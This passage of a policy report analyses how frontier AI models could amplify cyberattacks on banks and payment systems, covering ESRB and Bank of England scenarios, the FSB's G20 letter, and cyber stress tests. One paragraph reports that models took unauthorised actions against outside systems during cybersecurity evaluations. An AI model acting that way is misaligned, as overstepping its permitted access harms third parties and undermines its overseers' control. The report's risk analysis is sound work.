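German and Dutch officials likewise knew of no successful attacks on 22 October, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said the flaws were harder to exploit than expected. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. News of another serious PHP flaw, this time without an emergency patch, came the same day (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal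 another major PHP2Shell bug*).

Irei asked in December whether quick patching had prevented a disaster or the danger had been exaggerated. Quick patching can't be the whole explanation, because many servers run outdated versions of PHP, some of which may never receive a fix, and attackers did not overrun those either. The difficulty of exploiting the flaws probably mattered more. Filters that block malicious traffic before it reaches a server may also have helped.

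The attacks supported Bailey's point about reliability, since attackers knew about a critical flaw in software that most websites use and still mostly failed to exploit it. They also supported the IMF's concern about scale, with millions of attempts within a day or so of the fix. The sequence of events matched the patching race, except that the leak gave attackers a head start before they could study the patch.

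PHP2Shell arrived with a run of other critical vulnerabilities, including at least one in GitLab, which programmers use to manage code, and commentators called the month "Black October". Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were stretched. A few weeks earlier, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos to everyone. By 30 October he largely stood by that but admitted he was nervous. He also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance that week, but he does not treat it as good evidence about AI because thieves have robbed crypto firms for years.

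PHP mostly runs websites, and banks settle with one another through other systems. A bank that takes its website down for a few hours annoys its customers, who can usually still pay by card. If the next flaw is easy to exploit and is in a program that banks use to send payments, taking that program offline as a precaution would stop the payments.

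## Official scenarios of AI-driven attacks on finance

No attacker has yet used a software flaw to stop a country's payments, so authorities have had to use hypothetical scenarios to work out how one might. In July 2026 the ESRB and the Bank of England each published scenarios for attacks that use frontier AI models. In August the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors financial risks for the G20 group of large economies, wrote to finance ministers about the same danger.

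### The ESRB's warning

The ESRB's General Board, which includes central bank governors and supervisors, rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). It adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. The ESRB can issue warnings and recommendations, but only recommendations require the authorities that receive them to act or justify their inaction.

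*Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes a risky transition of a few years before AI strengthens banks' defences. The Board knows of no fully effective way to contain the risk during this period if attacks hit many institutions at once.

The Board also wants the whole EU to have access to the best models, and it fears that poorly equipped institutions could make the financial system more vulnerable. US institutions got access first, and some EU institutions followed before Anthropic suspended its latest models. The access gap has probably narrowed since June, because EU banks can now download a strong Chinese open-weight model and search their own software for flaws, though attackers can also use such a model to find flaws.

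The ESRB's July note, which contains the analysis behind the warning, ends with three scenarios in order of severity.

### Small banks lose their customers

In the mildest scenario, criminal gangs and some state-backed hackers who want money get hold of frontier models. They attack smaller banks, non-bank financial firms and crypto companies, which have weak security and assets that are easy to steal. Some crypto companies go bankrupt. Most banks lose little, and authorities have to resolve (restructure or wind down) only one.

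Payments continue throughout, but customers of smaller banks still move their deposits to larger ones for fear that their bank will be next. Investors also shift money from non-bank firms in the EU to firms elsewhere. Rating agencies then downgrade smaller banks as a group, which raises their borrowing costs and drives out more money.

This scenario depends most on customers leaving banks that were not attacked, because mild unease about a whole group of banks can move far more money than alarm about the victims. Suppose 100 small banks hold €1 billion of deposits each, and attackers hit five of them. If those five lose 5 percent of their deposits and the other 95 lose 1 percent, €250 million leaves the attacked banks and €950 million leaves the others.

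The evidence is mixed on whether cyberattacks would drive depositors from small banks to bigger ones. Small US banks saw only modest outflows after past attacks. Depositors did flee to bigger banks in the runs of March 2023, but those runs had other causes. If attacks did move deposits this way, an attack on one of the biggest banks would become more dangerous, because more of the country's money would depend on it.

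### Spies inside the large banks

In the espionage scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and their intelligence services use them to break into large EU banks, central banks and supervisors. Within three months they have hidden access to most of these institutions. The large banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise. The ECB and several national central banks see more sophisticated attacks than usual but remain convinced that none has succeeded.

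The stolen information reaches companies outside the EU, which use it to anticipate EU banks' plans and outbid them. EU banks earn thinner margins and gradually lose market share. The ESRB also expects public trust to suffer if customers' data is stolen. Because the financial system keeps working, this is espionage on a huge scale rather than a systemic event.

This scenario requires the intruders to stay hidden in most of the large institutions at once. Bailey noted in July that current models struggle to do this, and AISI ran its tests without active defenders. An intelligence service could get around this weakness by using a model to find a way in and then having its own specialists take over. It would also have to use the information sparingly, because a bank that kept narrowly losing contracts would eventually look for a leak.

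The same access would be more dangerous if the intruder wanted to cause damage, because someone who can copy a central bank's files may also be able to delete them. The ESRB lists both long-term theft and large-scale disruption among the possible uses of a hidden foothold.

### An attack on payment and settlement systems

The ESRB's most severe scenario begins when a hostile state obtains a fully working frontier model. (The ESRB lists the attackers as second-tier cyber powers but describes the state as highly capable in the story.) Intelligence agencies learn of this but wrongly conclude that the state will mostly attack defence, energy and water. The state instead looks for flaws in the EU's financial market infrastructures, establishes footholds there and prepares a disinformation campaign to frighten the public.

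Some infrastructures detect some of the intrusions, but EU institutions have no comparable model and no common system for sharing the traces that AI-driven attacks leave. The state realises it can no longer hide its use of the model and fears the model will leak, so it attacks early with whatever access it has and launches the disinformation campaign. It also leaks the model deliberately so that criminals and activists can join in. The infrastructures' fallback systems cannot cope, and the scenario ends with severe short-term and long-term damage across the EU financial sector.

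| | Small banks lose customers | Spies in large banks | Attack on core infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | Isolated victims, never many together | None | Several infrastructures, plus victims of opportunists |
| Duration against the settlement deadline | Not stated | No outage | Not stated |
| Substitute | Larger banks | Not needed | Fallback systems, which fail |
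| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | Deposits leave banks that nobody attacked | Slow loss of market share | Assumed to be severe |

The harm in the ESRB's core infrastructure scenario depends mostly on the fallback systems failing, which the ESRB assumes in a single sentence. The TARGET outage of February 2025 makes that assumption believable, since the central banks' fallback handled very few payments. That outage did little lasting harm because it ended the same evening. The ESRB does not say how long its attack would last, so the harm could be similarly limited or far worse.

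Britain's National Risk Register describes a cyberattack on financial infrastructure. In the worst case, attackers overwrite the data on its hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. People lose confidence in their balances and withdraw their money (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Basic payments would presumably return long before the systems were fully restored.

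Leaking the model now looks less important than it did in June, because criminals and activists can already download GLM-5.3. Opportunists might do more harm by tying up the forensic firms that victims need and making it harder for authorities to tell who was behind each attack.

### Scenarios without probabilities

The ESRB states that its scenarios imply no likelihood and that it wrote them to support discussion, not to predict events. This matters most for the coordinated attack, which requires five steps: the state must obtain the model, intelligence agencies must misread its plans, the footholds must reach several infrastructures, the fallbacks must fail and the public must lose confidence. The scenario can be unlikely as a whole even if each step is plausible. If each step had an even chance of following the previous one, the chance of all five would be 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

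Readers can also underestimate the risk if they judge it by a single scenario. An attacker might reach the same result by many other routes, and the chance that at least one of them works could be much higher than the chance of that scenario.

The move from "elevated" to "severe" therefore rests on other evidence, mainly tests of AI models and the number of flaws the models find. That evidence is about how easily attackers can get in. Nobody has shown how often a break-in at a payment system would defeat its fallbacks, or how much AI has raised the chance of a crisis.

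Without such an estimate, authorities cannot work out how much to spend on protection. Suppose a crisis would cost €500 billion. A measure that cut the annual chance of a crisis by one percentage point would be worth €5 billion a year, but a measure that cut it by a tenth of a point would be worth only €500 million. The scenarios are compatible with either figure. They are more useful for finding gaps that would be worth closing at almost any probability of a crisis, such as the lack of a common system for sharing signs of an attack.

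### The Bank of England's three scenarios

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee agreed that the danger from AI-driven cyberattacks depends on how fast AI's hacking ability improves, how far that ability spreads to malicious users and how quickly firms adapt, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026). The Bank's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) combined these factors into three "indicative" scenarios.

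| | Best case | Alternative | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's hacking ability | No rapid gains | Improves, but still can't reliably beat well-defended targets alone | Improves rapidly |
| Access for attackers | Spreads slowly | Not specified | Spreads quickly, through leaks or open-weight models |
| Firms' defences | Keep pace | Strong at large firms, uneven elsewhere | Too slow |
| Known flaws still unfixed | Broadly stable | No rapid rise at the firms themselves | Rise sharply |
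| Main danger | Constant patching and reliance on a few AI companies | Failure of a shared supplier or of telecoms or energy | Simultaneous attacks on banks and suppliers |

Even the best case includes more outages from hurried patching. In the worst case, attackers may exploit the same flaw at several firms at the same time, or firms may rush out untested patches to prevent this. Suppliers cannot help all their clients at once, and the disruption may reach payments, trading, clearing and settlement. Confidence weakens because nobody can judge the scale of the problem while it is happening.

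The alternative scenario is the closest to what has already happened. A shared supplier fails because of an attack, a precautionary shutdown or a patching problem, and many of its customers stop operating at the same time. The attacks on ION, C-Edge and the Fedwire supplier fit this description, but none became a crisis. The scenario would probably become systemic only if a much more important supplier failed or several suppliers failed at once.

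The worst case requires all three factors to go wrong, and they are linked. When the best models improve quickly, open-weight models soon follow, and firms have less time to adapt. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. If each factor had a one-in-three chance of going wrong and they were independent, the combined chance would be about 4 percent. If rapid improvement had a one-in-three chance and each of the other two factors then had a two-in-three chance of going wrong, the combined chance would be about 15 percent.

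The Bank's scenarios also give supervisors a reason to track how many serious flaws banks have not fixed. They can ask banks for this number every month, and a steady rise would suggest that the system was moving towards the worst case. Supervisors have no comparable signal that a hostile state is quietly preparing an attack.

### What changed by November

By late November two of the three factors had worsened. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records further growth in frontier AI, especially in open-weight models and in AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. In July the Bank had estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading models. It now describes cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to financial stability, although it still considers the UK financial system resilient.

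There is less evidence on the remaining factor, firms' defences. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, in which 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. This shows that firms have noticed the problem, but not how fast they are patching.

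In November, the Bank of England also raised concerns about the difficulty of controlling AI agents, both alone and in groups. Martin reports that during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, models took unauthorised actions against outside systems. Every ESRB scenario involves a human attacker with a motive, so none covers an agent that breaks into a bank's supplier while pursuing some other task. Investigators who looked for a motive in such a case would be misled.

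### The letter to the G20

In an August letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey warned that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across markets (FSB, 2026). Bailey chairs the FSB and also runs the Bank of England, so the letter takes the argument to an international audience but is not an opinion independent of the Bank's.

Martin describes this as the most immediate concern facing the global financial system. The FSB's press release more narrowly describes cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI. The same letter also discusses government debt, private credit and investors' growing use of borrowed money.

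Differences between countries could make an attack worse, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*. For example, if a bank in a country with weak recovery rules is offline for a week, banks in a country with strict rules may run short of cash even with perfect backups, because the payments they expect from abroad do not arrive.

Bailey asked financial firms to prepare for simultaneous failures and to be able to rebuild their systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with no surviving software or data. He also asked governments to support the safe release of advanced models, and noted that many countries lack safeguards for this. Financial regulators can enforce the first request but have little power over AI companies.

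When the letter appeared, conditions looked closer to the Bank's best case than its worst. Companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but Martin reported that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws.

### Does an attack need a weak moment?

The main objection to all these scenarios predates frontier AI. In a 2016 column, *Cyber risk as systemic risk*, the economists Jon Danielsson, Morgane Fouché and Robert Macrae argued that almost all cyber risk is a problem for individual firms. They thought a cyberattack would cause a systemic crisis only if it coincided with other events that had already damaged confidence in the financial system, and that attackers would find this very hard to time.

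Recent incidents fit this view. When a cyberattack or an outage left some institutions short of cash, others were willing to lend to them or wait for their money. Lenders are much less willing when they already suspect that a borrower might fail. Eisenbach and colleagues also found in simulations that an attack on a top-five US bank would have done much more damage in the turmoil of March 2020 than on an average day that year.

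The ESRB's scenario of a coordinated attack does not specify the condition of markets, and the attacker strikes when it fears discovery rather than when the system is weak. If Danielsson and his co-authors are right, such an attack would probably cause a severe but short disruption rather than a crisis.

### Waiting for a panic

An attacker can gain access, wait for a market panic to make the news and then strike, without having to cause or predict the panic. The difficulty is staying hidden until then. Suppose a severe market panic has a 1 in 60 chance of starting in any month, or about one every five years, and defenders have a 5 percent chance of finding the intruder each month. The panic would then start before the intruder is found about 25 percent of the time. If the monthly chance of discovery is 2.5 percent, that rises to about 40 percent.

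A patient state could plausibly do that, and AI could make success more or less likely. It may help defenders find intruders sooner. It may also help an attacker who has lost one foothold gain another within days, so that discovery sets the attacker back much less.

A state would still need a reason to attack. Many governments trade with the countries they might target, hold assets there, and would expect retaliation. War weakens these restraints and can also cause the market stress that the attacker is waiting for, although the two are separate events in the timing argument. The Bank of England noted in July that geopolitical tension raises the risk of cyberattacks, which could coincide with other stresses and amplify them.

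### Meeting one by chance

Criminals have little interest in timing their attacks, but if attacks are frequent, one may coincide with a panic by chance. If the system is fragile for one month in ten, a single major attack has a 10 percent chance of occurring in a fragile month. With ten such attacks spread at random, the chance that at least one occurs in a fragile month is about 65 percent.

However, only attacks large enough to disrupt the financial system matter here. Even a thousand thefts from small banks would not have the same effect as the failure of a payment system, and the evidence that AI has made the largest attacks more frequent is still weak. Malicious acts cause relatively few of the major incidents at euro area banks, so a large accident may be more likely than a large attack to coincide with a month of financial stress.

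### Markets in November 2026

The risk of a financial crisis depends as much on how often the system is fragile as on how often attackers strike. In November the Bank of England found that government bond yields were near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. Hedge funds were still using borrowed money to hold large amounts of government debt, and their selling had helped push up French yields. AI companies' financing had become more complex and circular, which tied parts of the financial system more closely together. Large technology firms' AI-related bond issues were on course to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

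Borrowing makes these markets sensitive to small shocks. Suppose a hedge fund holds €100 million of bonds, bought with €98 million of borrowed money and €2 million of its own. If prices fall by 1 percent, the fund's own money halves to €1 million. If its lenders insist on the same ratio of debt to the fund's own money, it can now hold only €50 million of bonds and must sell €49 million. Other funds with the same trades must sell too, so prices fall further. A cyberattack that stopped funds from renewing their loans could force similar sales even if prices had not moved.

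These weaknesses last for months or years, so an attacker would not need exceptional timing to strike while they are present. But they had not yet caused a panic. British government bond markets worked well through the autumn, and little of the trouble in French bonds spread elsewhere. The ECB also judged that euro area banks had ample liquidity and capital. An attack in November would have hit a system with more weaknesses than usual, but banks still trusted each other.

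An AI-driven attack might also cause a market fall, rather than just coincide with one. If a model helped to shut down a payment system, governments might restrict such models, and investors might then doubt the earnings on which AI companies' shares and bonds depend. This chain of events is speculative, and no official scenario includes it.

The timing argument is weakest for long-lasting attacks. An outage that ends the same evening would probably become a crisis only during an existing panic. But if attackers destroyed a major bank's records, as in the ESRB's 2020 Bank Y scenario, its customers and lenders could spend weeks not knowing what they were owed, which could start a panic even in a calm market.

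## Cyber stress tests at the Bank of England and the European Central Bank

In a cyber stress test, authorities devise a hypothetical disruption and rely on banks to report which services would fail, how long repairs would take and what the banks would do in the meantime. The Bank of England ran such tests in 2022 and 2024 and launched a third in April 2026. The ECB tested 109 banks in 2024.

### Why the attack always succeeds

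In a capital stress test, supervisors describe a severe recession and each bank estimates its losses. A bank that starts with capital worth 14 percent of its risk-adjusted assets might end with 9 percent, and supervisors can compare that figure with the minimum they require.

Cyber stress tests have no single number like this, as Baudino (2026) explains in *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, a BIS brief. A bank's balance sheet doesn't show how fast its engineers can rebuild a database. Supervisors instead ask when payments would resume, how staff would send urgent payments until then, and who can order the bank to disconnect from a partner.

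In these stress tests, the authorities assume that the attack has already succeeded. The lessons therefore also apply to accidents, since a bank has to restore a damaged database whether the cause was a hacker or a faulty update. Other exercises, in which hired specialists attack a bank's live systems, check whether intruders could get in.

The tests go out of date more slowly than AI models improve. Better models make break-ins more likely, but a corrupted database needs much the same repair whether an AI model or a person corrupted it. However, AI could change how many banks need that repair at the same time.

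Banks' repair times cannot simply be added together like capital shortfalls, because some repairs can happen at the same time. If ten banks each need six hours, the system is back in six hours when they can work in parallel, but in sixty when each has to wait for data from the one before. Authorities therefore have to examine how the banks' plans depend on one another.

Baudino distinguishes system-focused tests, such as the Bank of England's, from firm-focused tests, such as the ECB's. A system-focused test usually brings together a fairly small group of volunteers from one market to see how their decisions affect one another. A firm-focused test is usually compulsory and covers many banks, so that supervisors can find the weak ones.

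### A deadline, and the test that changed it

An impact tolerance is the longest disruption to a service that an authority considers tolerable. In March 2021, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee set one for the whole financial system, with a deadline of the end of the value date for payments. Individual firms set tolerances for their own services under separate rules.

The 2022 test explored what would happen if firms missed the deadline because their data was wrong. The Bank invited some smaller firms as well as systemic ones. In the scenario, an attacker with an insider's help changes payees' details at two firms at once, so that payments go to the wrong accounts. The firms discover this outside business hours. Participants could adapt the details to their own systems as long as the scenario stayed equally severe. Breeden and Mackinnon (2023), two Bank officials, reported the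 results in *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test*.

Suppose an attacker has altered 10,000 of the million payments a bank is due to make in the morning, and the bank can't tell which. It can send them all, including 10,000 to the wrong people, or hold them all and delay 990,000 correct ones. Holding them until staff can compare them with a clean copy may be better, even if that takes until the next day.

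The test strengthened the committee's view that missing the deadline can sometimes be the safer choice. It also showed that a firm might be unable to restore its service until another institution, such as a payment system, had recovered. In March 2023 the committee changed the tolerance to allow for both situations. Firms should still be able to complete payments on the due date. When that is impossible or unwise, they must have prepared and tested ways to limit the harm until the service returns.

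The new wording is more realistic but harder to enforce, because it requires judging whether a firm was wise to miss the midnight payment deadline, not just checking whether it did. The firm will usually have the best information for making that judgement.

The test also produced advice on limiting the harm from late payments. A customer whose wages have not arrived can still pay the rent if the bank extends an overdraft, so Breeden and Mackinnon asked firms to make sure they could offer credit or emergency cash to many customers at once. They also asked payment systems and other infrastructures to prepare to supply clean data, because a bank whose own records are suspect needs outside records to check them against. Firms that planned to reroute payments had to consider whether the alternative system had enough capacity for the extra payments.

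The ESRB has developed a similar idea for the EU, called a systemic impact tolerance objective. Authorities would decide in advance how much disruption to a critical function the financial system can bear, then judge a real incident against that level. This is a practical use for the thresholds in Ros's study, but it provides a method for setting limits rather than a common EU deadline like the British one.

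### Settlement between large firms

The Bank's 2024 test moved from household payments to wholesale settlement, which is settlement between financial firms. Banks that provide settlement services took part, as did users of those services, including representatives of insurers and building societies. They worked through a suspected cyberattack, a confirmed one and a longer one, all of which made settlement data unreliable.

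Mackinnon and Benjamin (2025) report in *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* that the participants had well-developed plans for restoring their own services, but that most did not have a mature understanding of the committee's tolerance, then three years old, or of how an outage could make the financial system unstable.

To help firms think beyond their own systems, the Bank published a method for tracing what it calls a route to financial instability. A firm starts with a list of warning signs, sorted by the operational, financial and confidence channels, and then arranges them in the order in which it would expect them to appear. For a custody bank, or custodian, a route built from these signs might look like this:

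1. The custodian finds errors in its settlement records and suspects an attack.
2. It stops settling trades, and other firms disconnect from it.
3. A pension fund that has sold bonds does not receive the cash.
4. The fund needs that cash for a margin call, so it sells other assets.
5. Other customers do the same, and the gap between buying and selling prices widens.
6. Lenders demand more collateral and hold on to their own cash.
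7. Firms stop trading because they doubt that their trades will settle.

Mackinnon and Benjamin regard that last step as the point at which the market itself stops working properly and financial instability becomes a risk. The method is useful for showing where someone could intervene. For example, the custodian could break this chain at the third step by lending the pension fund the missing cash. The method does not estimate how likely any step is, and a firm could easily write a route that would never happen.

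The custodians and other providers in the test were able to lend, but they did not know how much their customers would need in a long outage. For example, a custodian that can lend £10 billion would run out in five days if its customers' shortage grew by £2 billion a day, but in two days if it grew by £5 billion a day. A custodian that does not know its customers' needs can't tell the authorities how long its lending would last.

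Some participants chose to process no payments during the disruption, partly because each payment made by hand would have to be reconciled afterwards. They also thought that paying some customers before others would break the Financial Conduct Authority's rules on treating customers fairly. The regulator replied that a firm that prioritises payments important to financial stability is unlikely to break the rules, and that one that rigidly processes payments in the order they arrive is more likely to.

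That was probably the test's most useful result, because a misunderstanding about the rules could have stopped banks from sending their most important payments in a real attack. The regulator could clear it up with a short explanation.

Disconnection was a harder problem because a firm that disconnects from a clearing or settlement system to protect others also loses the ability to send payments by hand. Mackinnon and Benjamin suggested that firms explore keeping a reduced connection for these payments, much as BNY kept processing trades for ICBC's American unit.

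Participants also acknowledged that an outside firm might need longer than the committee's tolerance allows to confirm that it was safe to reconnect. In a confirmed attack, the system could therefore miss the deadline even if every bank repaired its computers on time.

### The ECB's test of 109 banks

The ECB (2024) launched its test in January 2024 and announced the results on 26 July. In the test's scenario, every preventive measure fails and an attack badly damages the databases of each bank's core systems. Banks had to show that they could activate their crisis plans, inform customers and the police, work out which services had failed, and restore their data from backups.

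All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and sent documents for supervisors to check. The ECB chose 28 of them for closer examination, to represent different countries and kinds of bank. These banks had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors also visited them.

The published findings are brief. Banks had response and recovery plans, but some needed improvement. The ECB gave each bank individual feedback and encouraged banks to prepare for a wider range of scenarios, meet their own recovery targets and understand their dependence on critical suppliers. The results fed into its annual review of each bank but did not affect the extra capital it advises banks to hold.

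The ECB published no recovery times, so outsiders cannot tell whether a typical bank would need six hours or six days to recover. Keeping them secret makes sense because a list of slow banks would help attackers choose a target, but depositors and investors then have to take the authorities' reassurance on trust.

The evidence is better on whether the test changed what banks did. *Disciplining digital risk* (2026), a BIS working paper, uses confidential data from 2019 to 2024 on the 109 banks to estimate how much each should have been spending on cybersecurity, given its risks and finances. It labels banks that spent less as laggards. After the ECB announced the test, cybersecurity investment across all the banks rose by about 45 percent, and laggards increased theirs by about 80 percent relative to the others.

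The 45 percent figure is hard to interpret because every bank in the data took the test, and banks might have spent more in 2024 anyway. The comparison between banks is stronger evidence, though some laggards may only have postponed purchases they were about to make. If that explained everything, all the laggards should have caught up, but those that supervisors watched closely increased their spending most, and the others changed little.

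The researchers conclude that scrutiny can make banks invest even without a fine or a capital charge. But more spending does not guarantee faster recovery, and the ECB's latest annual review still found weaknesses at most banks.

### Rehearsals and the 2026 test

A stress test gives participants weeks or months to think. Britain also runs real-time simulations, known as SIMEX, in which firms and authorities have to coordinate during a fictional crisis. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between the authorities and the industry, develops them.

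The 2018 exercise simulated a long and widespread cyberattack. Afterwards, participants spent more time working through the consequences of a prolonged outage at one of the world's most important banks, according to the Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise*. QA Financial reported that fifty regulated firms took part in 2022. The 2024 scenario was an infrastructure failure so serious that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024).

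In October 2026 the group simulated a disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank's third stress test, which began in April, uses a matching scenario of failures at a cloud provider and other suppliers. The simulation can therefore show how people react under time pressure, while the stress test examines the consequences in more detail. Findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's page *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, which uses the tests' new name.

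On 20 October, in the same month, customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Bank of Scotland and Revolut reported problems after a real outage at Google Cloud (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). The Bank can compare what firms did that day with what they say they would do in the test.

The four questions show how much of each scenario the authorities have made public.

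| | Bank of England 2022 | Bank of England 2024 | ECB 2024 | Bank of England 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions that lost a service at once | Two firms with corrupted data | Settlement providers and their customers; number unpublished | Each of 109 banks, working through its own attack | Users of a cloud provider and other suppliers |
| Duration against the settlement deadline | Some payments could miss it | Safe reconnection could take longer than the deadline allows | Recovery times unpublished | Findings due in 2027 |
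| Substitute | Other payment systems, if they have room | Manual processing, for firms that stay connected | Backups and each bank's own workarounds | Findings due in 2027 |
| Losses or withdrawals elsewhere | Customers without money they expected | Customers short of cash; possible forced sales | Not the focus of the test | Findings due in 2027 |

### Adding AI to the scenario

None of the completed tests had an AI-driven scenario. The Bank of England will include one in its 2027 test, Business Quarter reported in November 2026. The Bank also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities themselves would coordinate if several incidents involving frontier AI happened at once.

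Bailey explained the change in his July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. He expected the tests would need to put more weight on disruption that hits many firms at once and on linked failures among technology suppliers. He also wrote that AI raises the bar for what counts as a "severe but plausible" scenario, the standard that British firms have to plan for. If so, a bank that passed its own checks a year ago may no longer meet the standard, even if nothing at the bank has changed.

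The ECB first asked the banks it supervises directly for an action plan on frontier AI and cyber risk, due by 31 October 2026, according to Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*. To give them time, it postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. An action plan is easier to produce than a working recovery, so the ECB should also require banks to prove that their plans work, as 28 banks had to in the 2024 test.

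The Bank of England may also examine AI through a different kind of test, its system-wide exploratory scenario, which follows a market shock through banks, asset managers and other investors. Turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next scenario, but the Bank has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Officials worry that trading programs could all react to a shock in the same way, that AI shares could crash, and that new models could expose weak cyber defences.

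The cyber stress tests concentrate on computer failures, and the market exercises on falling prices. If Danielsson and his co-authors are right that a cyberattack can cause a crisis only when the financial system is already vulnerable, the authorities also need a scenario in which computers fail and prices fall in the same week.

### Can banks predict their own recovery?

Most of the recovery times in these tests are the banks' own estimates. Even at the ECB, 81 of the 109 banks did not have to perform the real recovery test. Engineers' honest estimate that they can restore a database in six hours can still be wrong, because it counts from when they know what has failed. In the TARGET outage, diagnosis took much longer than the switch to the second site. One lesson from a Danish test, which Baudino also reviewed, was to use conservative assumptions about recovery times.

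Banks can also give honest recovery estimates that cannot all be met at once. Suppose 20 banks each expect to recover in two days with help from the same forensic firm, which can work with five banks at a time. Each estimate is correct if only that bank is hit, but if all 20 are hit together, the last five finish on the eighth day. Supervisors could identify such conflicts by asking each bank which outside firms it would call and comparing the lists.

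*Using Simulations for Cyber Stress Testing Exercises*, by Khiaonarong, Korpinen and Islam, uses records of individual payments to simulate attacks at different times on a major bank, a critical supplier, a large-value payment system or a currency settlement system. This allows the resulting stress to be estimated without relying on banks to guess how the effects would spread. But payment records cannot show whether a frightened manager would disconnect, so simulations and stress tests are best used together. Authorities could double the recovery times that banks report and calculate how many other banks would run short of cash.

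### Missing participants

The Bank's tests are voluntary, and it will invite all systemic firms in rotation. Volunteers may speak more openly about their weaknesses, particularly since the Bank does not publish individual results. A firm that knows it is badly prepared has a reason to decline, though it might be uncomfortable refusing its own regulator.

Rotation creates a different problem, because contagion depends on the links between firms. If a test included ten of 40 firms chosen at random, any two particular firms would have about a 6 percent chance of both taking part. The Bank can test many more of these links by choosing firms that deal with one another, but it then learns less about links between markets.

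Suppliers matter most for the 2026 test. The Bank of England plans to involve firms it does not regulate only as observers and advisers, so cloud companies would not have to work through their own recovery. Participating banks would have to assume how long the cloud would be down. In the AWS outage, a bank that expected service to return once the original fault was repaired would have underestimated the downtime by almost twelve hours.

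### One crisis at a time

Each of these tests follows a single incident, or variations on it, although one incident can hit many firms. In November 2025, a trade association for US securities firms instead simulated a major hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, an outage at a financial market infrastructure and a zero-day attack by a state, all at the same time (SIFMA, 2026). The exercise involved nearly 1,000 participants and strained their resources.

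That combination is very unlikely, and firms can learn little from a test with too many disasters except that they would be overwhelmed. Two failures would often be enough to reveal that firms share a fallback. Mackinnon and Benjamin list ways for firms to make a scenario harsher, such as a longer outage, a worse time of day, volatile markets or the failure of the first backup. Firms can use the list to vary a test without repeating the whole exercise, and a second attack during recovery would be a natural addition.

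### Learning at the speed of a letter

The tests take far longer than Chinese models took to catch up with Anthropic's Mythos on simpler tasks. The Bank announced its plans for the 2022 test in December 2021 and published the findings 15 months later. The 2026 test began in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos, and its findings will come at least 14 months later. On a similar timetable, the findings from the 2027 AI scenario would appear in 2028.

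Authorities answer these criticisms by pointing to the tests' purpose. Baudino notes that authorities usually treat the tests as exploratory exercises to learn from, with no pass or fail, partly because the method is only a few years old. The long timetable gives firms time to examine their plans carefully. The Bank also aims to help firms and the sector respond together. Mackinnon and Benjamin acknowledge that nobody can rehearse every decision.

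This is a good defence of the tests as a way to improve coordination. The 2022 test helped change the committee's tolerance, and the 2024 test led a regulator to clear up a dangerous misunderstanding. Both lessons remain useful however good AI models become. The defence is weaker if the public expects the tests to show that the system can withstand an attack, because a test without a pass mark cannot show that.

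Firms have also learned more slowly than the letters suggest they should. In March 2023 Breeden and Mackinnon urged firms to identify critical payments and send them first, yet some participants in the next test still chose to send nothing. According to the 2023 letter, the industry had already developed a framework for reconnecting after an attack, but in July 2025 it was still working out best practice. The participants and the market were different, so this does not prove that anyone ignored the advice. But if a lesson takes more than two years to pass from one group of firms to another, the Bank could shorten the delay by sending urgent findings to all firms as soon as a workshop ends and leaving the full report for later.

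## Cloud and AI model providers as single points of failure

Many banks rely on the same few cloud providers, such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They also increasingly rent AI models from developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A supplier becomes a single point of failure when many banks depend on it and cannot replace it quickly enough if it fails, so the danger depends on both how many banks use it and what they use it for.

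### How concentrated the suppliers are

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey British financial firms about their use of AI every two years. In 2026, 196 firms responded, and the three largest suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). In 2024, the top three suppliers in each category accounted for 73 percent of relationships with cloud providers, 44 percent with model developers and 33 percent with data suppliers, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The increase in cloud concentration may be smaller than these figures suggest, because different firms took part and the 2026 category includes computing as well as cloud.

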